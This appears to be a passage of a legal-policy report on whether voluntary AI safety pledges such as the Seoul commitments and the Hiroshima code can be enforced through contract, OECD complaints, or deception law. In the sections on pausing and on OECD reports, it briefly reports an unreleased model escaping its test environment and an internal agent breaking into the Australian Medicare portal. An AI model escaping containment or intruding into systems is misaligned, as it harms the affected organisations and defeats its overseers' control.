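### The text and its signatories

The commitments, which AGORA reproduces in full, aim for companies to manage the risks of their frontier AI effectively, be accountable for developing and deploying it safely, and be appropriately transparent about how they do so. Of the eight numbered commitments, five cover managing risk, one covers accountability and two cover transparency. The companies also affirm good practices such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do something dangerous) and publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations.

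The only promise with a deadline is in the introduction, where each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original sixteen signatories, according to MLex (2025). This brought the total to twenty companies, three of them Chinese.

The pledge covers only "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Companies can use this definition to leave models out. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. OpenAI's claim was plausible, since its own reasoning models did better on many tests. But a developer whose best model trails its competitors' could use the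 same argument to claim the pledge covers none of its models.

### Which commitments a company could break

A commitment is more useful to a critic if an outsider can check whether the company has kept it. Most of the Seoul commitments have a part an outsider could check and a larger part the company decides for itself.

| Commitment | What an outsider could check | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
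| Introduction: publish a safety framework | Whether a document appeared by February 2025 | How demanding it is |
| I. Assess risks | Whether an assessment preceded deployment, if the company discloses it | The method, and whether to assess during training |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Whether thresholds, reasons and examples exist | Where the thresholds lie |
| III. Explain safeguards | Whether the framework describes them | Which safeguards are enough |
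| IV. Set out procedures, and stop if necessary | Whether written procedures exist | Whether a model's risks exceed the thresholds |
| V. Invest in better methods | Almost nothing | How much to invest |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Whether the company has named responsible people | What resources are "sufficient" |
| VII. Be transparent about all this | Whether it has published anything | What is too sensitive to publish |
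| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Whether an explanation exists | How detailed it is and when it appears |

The fourth commitment has the strongest wording in the text. Companies promise, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own model and judges its own safeguards. Suppose a developer's threshold is "significant help" to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and its tests show that novices do 30% better with the model than with a search engine. The developer can decide that 30% is not significant. If the threshold had been a 25% improvement on a named test, anyone who saw the result could tell that the model had crossed it.

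The commitments state that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. This has proved difficult even for the companies. Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it was quite unsure whether they had passed them. A court would face the same difficulty and have less information than the company.

Vague wording made compliance with an earlier pledge hard to assess. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues examined eight commitments that companies made to the US government from 2023. The text gave no clear test of compliance, so they divided it into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each. The sixteen companies scored 54% on average, and only 17% on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A zero meant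 only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Some companies may have kept their promises in private, and a claimant without access to internal documents could not tell which ones had.

The introduction weakens all eight Seoul commitments. It allows the companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes to "evolve in the future", provided that the companies explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. Quietly dropping a safeguard would break this condition, but a company might still meet it by announcing the change, even if it gave a poor reason.

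### Whether the pledge is a contract

A contract usually needs one side to make an offer and another to accept it, and the Seoul pledge has no obvious second side. The British and South Korean governments announced it, but the text contains no promise from either in return. A claimant might argue that the companies made an offer to the whole world. That argument succeeded in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), in which the maker of a flu remedy had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used it as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill won the £100 because she had accepted the offer by using the remedy. The Seoul text includes no comparable action for the public to take, so it is hard to see how anyone could accept an offer from the companies.

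English and American law also generally require consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for the other's promise. The companies got good publicity from the summit, but nothing in the text suggests that they made their promises in exchange for it. A customer who pays for a chatbot is paying for the service, not for the Seoul promises, and the terms of service often state that they are the whole agreement. The sentence about evolving approaches is also a problem, because if a company can change what it promised whenever it likes, a court may find that it promised too little to count. French and German law do not require consideration, which could matter for a company such as France's Mistral AI, but they still require an intention to be legally bound.

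The companies would first dispute that they intended to be bound, since they called the commitments voluntary. That word alone does not settle the question, because people enter nearly all contracts voluntarily. The text also uses "undertake" and "commit", verbs lawyers often use for binding promises, and English courts presume that parties to a commercial agreement intend it to be binding. But governments and companies in this field normally use "voluntary" to distinguish pledges from law, and a judge would probably read it that way. American courts do not require proof that the parties intended to be bound, though a clear sign that they wanted no legal effect can prevent a contract.

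The frameworks that companies publish under the pledge are also weak as promises because they describe policy. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a parent company's letter to a bank said it was "our policy" to ensure that its subsidiary could always pay its debts. The subsidiary collapsed and the bank sued the parent. The English Court of Appeal held that the letter described the parent's policy at the time and did not promise to keep it. A developer could argue that its safety framework likewise describes current policy without promising to maintain it.

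Someone who acted on the pledge might do better in the United States, where courts can enforce a promise without consideration if the promisor should have expected people to rely on it, they did rely on it, and injustice would otherwise result. Suppose a chain of clinics chooses a developer because it joined the Seoul commitments, spends $2 million connecting the developer's model to its records, and then learns that the developer will not publish a safety framework. The clinics would have a plausible argument, although the developer would reply that nobody should rely so heavily on a text that allows changes. A patient who had never heard of the pledge could not make this argument. In England, reliance of this kind can usually help only a defendant, because the Court of Appeal held in *Combe v Combe* (1951) that it does not create a new right to sue.

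Even if a court found a contract between the companies and the two governments, members of the public would need a right to enforce it. Under the UK's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the contract must identify the third party by name, class or description, and must either give them the right to sue or purport to benefit them. The Seoul text mentions the public and civil society only as possible participants in risk assessment.

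A member of the public suing over the Seoul commitments would have a much weaker claim than the one California's Supreme Court rejected in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974). Several companies had taken federal money in exchange for a promise to train and employ unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. They did not provide all the jobs, and residents sued. The court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts because the government had not intended to give them that right. Unlike someone suing over the Seoul commitments, the residents could point to real contracts and belonged to the group that the jobs were for.

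### The Wal-Mart workers' case

The closest precedent for a lawsuit based on a corporate code is probably *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009). The claimants worked in factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua that supplied Wal-Mart. The company's supply contracts set standards for pay, working hours, forced labour and child labour, and stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspections, to monitor them. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart gave advance notice of nearly all its audits, that inspectors were pressured to write positive reports, and that its low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break those standards.

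The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, assumed that all this was true and still upheld the dismissal of the case. Its opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, explains that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not accepted a duty to inspect. The relevant paragraph, headed "Right of Inspection", set out consequences for suppliers that broke the standards but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to check. Since Wal-Mart had not promised the suppliers that it would monitor them, the workers had no such promise to enforce.

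The suppliers had promised decent conditions, but they made that promise to Wal-Mart, so it gave the workers no claim against Wal-Mart. The court also rejected the workers' negligence claims, holding that Wal-Mart had never undertaken to protect them and that its inspections created no duty to do so. It refused to make Wal-Mart give up profits allegedly earned from the workers' mistreatment, because the connection between Wal-Mart and the workers was too remote.

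A claimant relying on the Seoul commitments would start from a worse position in contract law than one relying on Wal-Mart's standards, which were part of a binding contract. The Seoul text also shares a weakness with those standards because it sets no consequence for a company that fails to do what it describes.

The wording, however, is better for a claimant. A company that "commits" not to deploy a model is making a promise about its own conduct, and those words are hard to read as reserving a right. The developer also controls its model, whereas Wal-Mart did not run the factories. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence in releasing it. The hospital would not need to treat the pledge as a contract, and could use it to show which precautions the developer had thought necessary. It would still have to persuade the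 court that the developer owed it a duty of care and had caused the harm, which may be difficult when a criminal chose to misuse the model. Claims that a company's statements misled people also do not require a contract.

### Missing frameworks

The deadline for publishing safety frameworks was the clearest test of the Seoul commitments. Nine days after it passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. xAI had issued only a draft, promising an update within three months, and did not publish a finished version until August.

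By March 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Ten of the twelve were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined in February.

In December 2025 METR still listed the same twelve companies, and the count had not risen by early 2026. Of the remaining eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

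Some published frameworks also omit things the commitments require. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's had neither, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth commitment. METR also found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. This omission is less clearly a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk.

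Companies that published nothing faced only poor grades and some critical publicity. The commitments give neither host government the power to fine or expel a signatory. California or EU law now requires some developers to publish frameworks, whether or not they signed.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes how a company built and tested a model. A six-page card followed about three weeks later, and a longer report in late June. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 63 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. The letter accuses Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, particularly the eighth, on the role of outsiders. It says Google would not confirm,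 even when journalists asked, whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. In a statement to Fortune, which Nolan quotes, a spokesperson said that the company's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

The complaint about Google's silence was stronger than the complaint about delay. The eighth commitment requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that nobody outside had tested its model, but not by refusing to answer. However, the text sets no deadline and does not clearly require a new explanation for each model. Google could therefore argue that its August statement was enough, although the statement named only one tester and gave no dates.

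The letter asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, even if the company calls it experimental, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's testers and give the dates of their work. The Seoul commitments lack these rules, and if they had included them, Google would have had much less room to argue.

Google answered the letter publicly and confirmed that the UK institute had been among the testers. No fine or court order followed. The letter's signatories could embarrass Google, but the pledge gave them no right to the missing information.

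### Changes to the conditions for pausing

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, but OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to add it. The fourth Seoul commitment contains no exception for a competitor's behaviour.

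Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped an implied promise to pause if it could not keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. It kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports, but moved several stronger measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that the promise to pause had always been conditional, because the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote.

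On 10 February Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. In between, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks, so it did not simply avoid the subject. Still, a company can fairly easily keep a promise to stay below its thresholds if it can move them as its models approach them.

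Anthropic could defend the new policy under the Seoul text. The sentence about evolving approaches covers paragraphs I to VIII, which include the promise to stop, and Anthropic published its reasons as the sentence requires. A critic could answer that the sentence lets a company change how it controls risks, but not abandon a promise to stop. The critic's reading better fits the strong wording of the fourth commitment. Even on that reading, though, Anthropic would break the promise only by developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, not by rewriting its policy.

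Some observers lost trust as a result, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own promises. They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that a company will not keep. Honest wording also leaves critics less to enforce. Anthropic describes its new safety goals as "nonbinding", and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Because pausing is optional, an outsider cannot sue the company for choosing not to pause.

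In August 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. One of its unreleased models had escaped its test environment, in an incident that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also described early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework.

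This is some evidence that thresholds can influence a developer, although the escape alone might have made OpenAI act. The company also decided by itself when to stop and on what terms to continue. It was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and announced stronger safeguards for its release. This was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards at this level but does not forbid release.

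### Two later pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It calls for internal controls on models, outside evaluation and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. These agencies can investigate crimes and security threats, but a company does not commit a crime merely by failing to set up a committee. Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading business claims.

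The Joint Commitment has since been given deadlines. A White House task force expects the companies to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The pledge is easier to check than most of the Seoul commitments because it now sets a date by which each company should have specific things in place, such as a safety team. The task force could also notice and publicise a failure, whereas the Seoul text gives nobody that job. However, the task force has announced no penalty, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the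 arrangement as a path towards self-regulation.

The Dumfries House Principles followed in December 2026, after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the ten principles, which include keeping humans in control and building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and they have no known enforcer. Their wording is also much less definite than the Joint Commitment's deadlines, so even if a court were willing to hear the case, it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to be honest by design.

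## The Hiroshima code and its published reports

No body enforces the Hiroshima code, but the OECD keeps a public archive of organisations' answers to questions about their AI safety practices. Critics can use it to find out what a company claimed and when.

### The eleven actions

The code asks organisations to take eleven actions, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy summarises in *Hiroshima AI Process*. In outline, they should:

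1. Identify and reduce risks throughout development.
2. Look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do.
4. Share information about risks and incidents.
5. Adopt policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in security.
7. Develop ways of showing that content came from AI, such as watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on safety.
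9. Prioritise systems that address global problems, such as disease.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they use.

Public reporting is the easiest action to check. Under the code, companies should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, and outsiders can see whether they have done so. It would be almost impossible to prove that a company had failed to prioritise global problems. None of the eleven actions includes compensating people harmed by a company's systems.

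### How the reporting framework works

In March 2024 the G7's technology ministers asked the OECD to develop tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code. The OECD produced a questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Its seven sections cover risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI content, safety research and the use of AI for the public good.

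Most of the questions ask how an organisation does something, and some let it answer that it doesn't. One asks when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all". An organisation could therefore complete the questionnaire truthfully while admitting that it ignores much of the code.

The OECD's rules for the first version required organisations to report at least every twelve months. When it launched version 2.0, the OECD only "invited" them to update their reports annually. OpenAI and Microsoft first reported in April 2025, and their next reports did not appear until October 2026.

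Version 2.0 of the questionnaire dates from 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler and more structured, which should help smaller companies. It distinguishes organisations that develop models, build applications or only deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also accounts for AI agents, which the first questionnaire did not mention.

The first reports were hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of them, ranging from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one took a more model-specific approach. Several marked multiple questions as "not applicable". The new structure may solve some of these problems, but it does not provide the stronger verification that Bogen and colleagues also wanted. Researchers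 at the University of Tokyo had earlier proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but the proposal met objections.

### Who has reported

On 30 November 2026 the OECD's list contained 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 35 of them from 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, and Cohere first reported in 2026.

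Meta and xAI are not on the list. By May, more than 50 organisations, including Mistral AI and Amazon, had pledged to report under version 2.0. Six months later, fewer than half of them had a 2026 report. Mistral had no report on the list, and Amazon had only its 2025 one. The organisations had no fixed deadline, although the OECD had set 1 September as the cut-off for its next analysis.

No Chinese developer has reported either. To report, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation, and China seems to be none of these.

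The rest of the list includes Japanese telecoms companies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. French organisations filed ten reports in 2026 after none in 2025. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how much they cover the most capable models.

### What the OECD found in the reports

The OECD's conclusions have been mostly favourable. In a press release on its first full analysis, the OECD (2025) said leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, based on the first 19 reports, found that every participant described several layers of risk management. Larger companies often focused on risks to society, such as large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on risks in their own industries.

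It also found that disclosure about training data was inconsistent and that only a few large technology companies led the adoption of watermarking and similar tools. Companies that serve consumers frequently published detailed reports on their models, while those that sell to other businesses often gave this information only to clients. A person rejected by an employer's hiring software may therefore learn little about the software from its maker, because the client is the employer.

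The OECD relied on companies' own reports, so its favourable findings show what the companies were willing to claim. The gaps it found are probably more reliable, since a company has little reason to understate its own transparency.

### What the OECD does not check

The OECD states in the disclaimer beside its list that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them, and that each organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its own. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire can appear under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD says that listing them does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code.

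The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* repeated the first version's rules, under which OECD staff check only that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. The only penalty is removal from the brand page, which the OECD may impose on an organisation that has not reported for over a year, has given information it did not believe to be accurate, or has acted in a way "not in line with its submission".

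The last of these grounds is surprisingly broad. It could apply to a company whose report was true when written but whose conduct later changed. But the rules do not specify who would investigate, and the staff do not assess the substance of reports. The OECD may ask a company for supporting information, which it does not publish, but an outsider's complaint does not oblige it to ask. Even if the OECD did act, it would only remove the company from a web page.

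No authority enforces the code, and a person cannot sue a company merely for departing from it. But each report is a dated public statement by a named organisation, and the disclaimers make it slightly better evidence. The OECD does not edit reports, so a company cannot blame it for their wording. The company also confirms on submission that it has obtained the necessary internal authorisations, so it would struggle to disown a statement as the work of a junior employee. Whether a false answer makes the company liable depends on other law, such as consumer protection law.

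The wording of the confirmation would be another obstacle for a claimant. In the first version, organisations confirmed that their answers were accurate "at the time of submission" and to the best of their knowledge, so a company's 2025 report does not become false if the company abandons a practice it described there in 2026. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* makes organisations responsible for ensuring that their information is "accurate and up to date", but this may mean only that it must be current on the day they file.

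### Which answers could be proved false

The first reports by OpenAI and Anthropic both appeared on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers many questions in detail, while Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a section of its website.

The table sorts some of their answers into checkable facts, statements of intention and generalities.

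| Company | Answer | Type | What could disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It publishes a system card (a safety report on a model) or an addendum with each model release | Checkable fact | One release without either |
| Anthropic | All staff have security and privacy training when hired and every year | Checkable fact | Testimony from staff who had none |
| OpenAI | More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o before its launch | Checkable fact | Contracts and testing records |
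| OpenAI | It checks all image uploads for child sexual abuse material | Checkable fact | Logs of unchecked uploads |
| OpenAI | Models with "Critical" capabilities need sufficient safeguards before further development | Intention | Proof that it never meant to apply the rule |
| OpenAI | It wants its models to learn about the world, not private individuals | Intention | Proof that it wanted the opposite |
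| OpenAI | Its red-teaming is "rigorous" | Generality | Little short of proof that it did none |
| Anthropic | Its legal status aligns its governance with its mission | Generality | Almost nothing, since "aligns" is a matter of opinion |

An outsider could most easily test Anthropic's answer about system cards, because model releases are public. Answers that use words such as "each" and "all" are easier to challenge, because a single counterexample disproves them. Anthropic also answered that its public documents include all the information listed in one of the questions, from red-teaming results to risks to human rights, and anyone could check those documents for omissions.

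Most of the evidence about image uploads or staff training is inside the company, so a critic would probably need a whistleblower, a regulator with investigative powers or a court order to get it.

An answer can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's answer about "Critical" models mentions no exception, although OpenAI added the clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework that same month. The company could reply that its answer refers to the framework, where readers could find the clause. That reply is fair to a specialist, but perhaps less so to a customer who read only the report.

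Later events do not necessarily disprove an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote that it used monitoring systems for advanced agents that "track and enforce safe behavior". In June 2026, one of its internal agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The monitoring may have existed in 2025 and failed later, or it may have covered only some agents. A critic would have to show that the description was false when OpenAI submitted it. A company that repeated such a statement after learning of a serious failure would find it harder to claim that it believed what it wrote.

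Anthropic's links raise a different problem, because a company can change its web pages while the OECD report keeps its original date. A claimant relying on the Transparency Hub would have to prove what it contained on 15 April 2025, for example with an archived copy. About a third of the reports that Bogen and colleagues examined used links extensively.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

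The OECD has a complaint procedure, but under a separate instrument, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, disclosure and consumer interests. Each adhering government must set up a National Contact Point to promote them and hear complaints. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), 52 countries have one. Individuals and organisations from any country can complain to a Contact Point about a company operating in or from its country.

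If several countries are involved, the Contact Point first coordinates with its counterparts. It then decides whether the complaint merits further examination. If it accepts the complaint, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. Afterwards it publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations or a finding that the company did not observe the Guidelines. It may later check whether the company has done what it agreed or was advised to do.

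A complainant has to rely on the Guidelines, not the Hiroshima code, but the OECD's Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI connects the two. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives the guidance's publication date as 19 February 2026. The OECD wrote the guidance to help companies apply the Guidelines to AI. It sets out six steps, from adopting policies to providing remedies, and relates each step to provisions in other AI risk frameworks. The OECD also describes the Hiroshima reporting framework as aligned with the guidance.

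Suppose a developer states in its Hiroshima report that outside experts test all its models for bias, then sells an untested hiring model that rejects disabled applicants in several countries. A disability group could complain that the developer had not carried out due diligence. It could cite the guidance to show what a careful company would have done, and the report to show what the developer claimed to do.

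The developer could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed the code. The OECD acknowledges that existing AI frameworks deal less fully with remedies and with consulting affected people. But OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the guidance's final text for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. A complainant may therefore have little help from the guidance in showing that a risk was foreseeable.

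### Complaints about algorithms so far

No Contact Point appears to have accepted a complaint about a developer's advanced AI models. The closest completed case concerns automated decisions at Uber. In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch Contact Point, partly about how Uber blocked drivers and deactivated their accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation.

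In May 2025 the Contact Point found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three ways. One was that Uber's deactivation practices did not meet the requirements for transparency, non-discrimination and effective complaint procedures, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decision-making and alleged racial bias. The Contact Point reached this finding under the general Guidelines, without special rules on AI, so a complaint about a hiring or lending model seems plausible.

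In December 2021 an NGO filed a complaint alleging that Facebook had enabled Myanmar's military and others to incite violence against the Rohingya minority. The Irish Contact Point transferred the complaint to its American counterpart in June 2022, according to OECD Watch. The OECD's *An NGO & a social media company* still listed it as in progress in November 2024.

The procedure can also reach companies from countries that have not adhered to the Guidelines. In September 2025 the French Contact Point found that the retailer Shein, which the OECD describes as Chinese-Singaporean, had not observed several of the Guidelines' provisions. A Chinese AI developer operating in France could therefore face a complaint there, even though it seems unable to take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework.

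### What a Contact Point can and cannot order

A Contact Point cannot order a company to do anything, including attend mediation, and it cannot impose a fine, award compensation or take a model off the market. OECD Watch (2024) warns complainants that both the Guidelines and the complaint system are voluntary for companies, and advises them to make a complaint part of a broader strategy. In the hiring example, the Contact Point could recommend that the developer retest the model and compensate rejected applicants, but the developer could refuse.

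The OECD's figures for 2025 give some idea of the likely results. Contact Points closed 56 cases, of which they had accepted 30. They had accepted 86% of the cases from NGOs but only 39% of those from individuals. The gap may exist because NGOs choose stronger cases, but a person harmed by an AI system would probably still benefit from an organisation's help. Mediation took place in 40% of the accepted cases, and a quarter of those led to agreement.

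The choice of country can also matter, because only seven Contact Points issued findings on whether companies had observed the Guidelines in cases closed over the previous three years. Others may stop at recommendations, which are less useful to a complainant who wants an official statement that the company behaved badly. In 2025, Contact Points published follow-up statements on their recommendations in six cases. The company had fully implemented the recommendations in two cases and none of them in another two, and the Contact Point drew no conclusion in the remaining two.

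A finding can sometimes help the two sides settle later. In 2019 three NGOs complained to the UK Contact Point about Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar producers, over alleged human rights violations in Cambodia. The Contact Point found in 2022 that Bonsucro had breached the Guidelines on due diligence, and the parties reached an agreement after resuming talks in January 2025.

Cases concluded in 2025 took an average of 29 months, about twice as long as the recommended 12 to 14. AI developers often replace their models faster than that, so a recommendation to fix a particular model could arrive after the company had withdrawn it. A complainant would do better to ask for changes to how the company tests all its models.

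## Lawsuits built on what companies have said

A National Contact Point can only recommend that a company correct a false statement. A consumer authority can often fine the company, and a court can order it to compensate people who lost money. In these cases the company's pledge is evidence, and the legal duty comes from general laws on deception, securities or negligence.

### Deception under US federal law

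Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1983, deception has three elements:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

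The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer believed the claim. It presumes that express claims and claims about health and safety are material.

The agency has already used section 5 to enforce a voluntary international scheme. Under Privacy Shield, American companies could promise to follow a set of data protection principles, which made it easier for them to receive personal data from the EU. Flo Health, the maker of a period-tracking app, made that promise and told users it would keep their health data private. The FTC alleged that Flo had passed data about users' pregnancies to companies such as Facebook and Google, and Flo settled in 2021. Flo did not have to join Privacy Shield, but section 5 prohibited it from falsely claiming to follow the principles.

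This precedent is helpful but imperfect. The US government had assured the EU that the FTC would enforce Privacy Shield, but nobody has given such an assurance about the Seoul commitments or the Hiroshima code.

Individuals cannot sue under section 5. The FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice and seek penalties if the company disobeys, but winning refunds for consumers has been harder since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in October the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, though such a demand does not accuse them of wrongdoing.

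### Codes of conduct under EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) deals with broken pledges expressly. Under Article 6(2)(b), a business misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code of conduct that it has undertaken to follow, provided that:

- the commitment is firm and verifiable, rather than aspirational;
- the business indicates in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that the code binds it;
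- the breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as buying a subscription, that they would not otherwise have taken.

Calling a commitment "voluntary" is less of an obstacle here than in contract law, because the directive defines a code of conduct as rules that the law does not impose. But the code does not itself become law. In *Bankia* (C-109/17, 2018), the Court of Justice held that the directive does not oblige countries to penalise a business merely for breaking a code.

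Article 6(1) is more general and prohibits false information on subjects such as a product's characteristics and the extent of the business's commitments. In August 2025 Italy's competition authority fined Armani €3.5 million under the country's version of these rules. Armani had advertised its ethics and social responsibility, but the authority found unsafe conditions and illegal employment at workshops in its supply chain. Armani denied misleading anyone and said it would appeal. An AI developer's claims about safety testing could be challenged in the same way.

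### A Seoul promise and a Hiroshima answer

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to consumers in the United States and Europe for $20 a month. Its subscription page advertises that it is "bound by the Seoul commitments", but the developer never published the safety framework it had promised by February 2025. It also filed a Hiroshima report with the OECD, which states that an independent laboratory tests each new model for dangerous medical advice before release. When the developer filed the report, the laboratory had tested only two of the three models it had released.

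| Element | Missing safety framework | Untested model |
|---|---|---|
| US: likely to mislead | Probably met, since advertising the pledge after the deadline implies that the company kept it | Met, since one untested model makes "each" false |
| US: reasonable consumer | Arguable, since few customers know what the pledge requires | Met for anyone who reads the answer |
| US: material | Arguable, since the framework covers severe risks rather than everyday use | Probably met, since the claim concerns users' health |
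| EU: commitment in a code | Probably met | Doubtful, since the answer describes the company's own practice |
| EU: firm and verifiable | Met, since the promise names a document and a deadline | Doubtful, since the code leaves the choice of tests to companies |
| EU: company says the code binds it | Met by the subscription page | Not met by the report alone |
| EU: affects consumers' decisions | Arguable | Probably met if customers see the claim |

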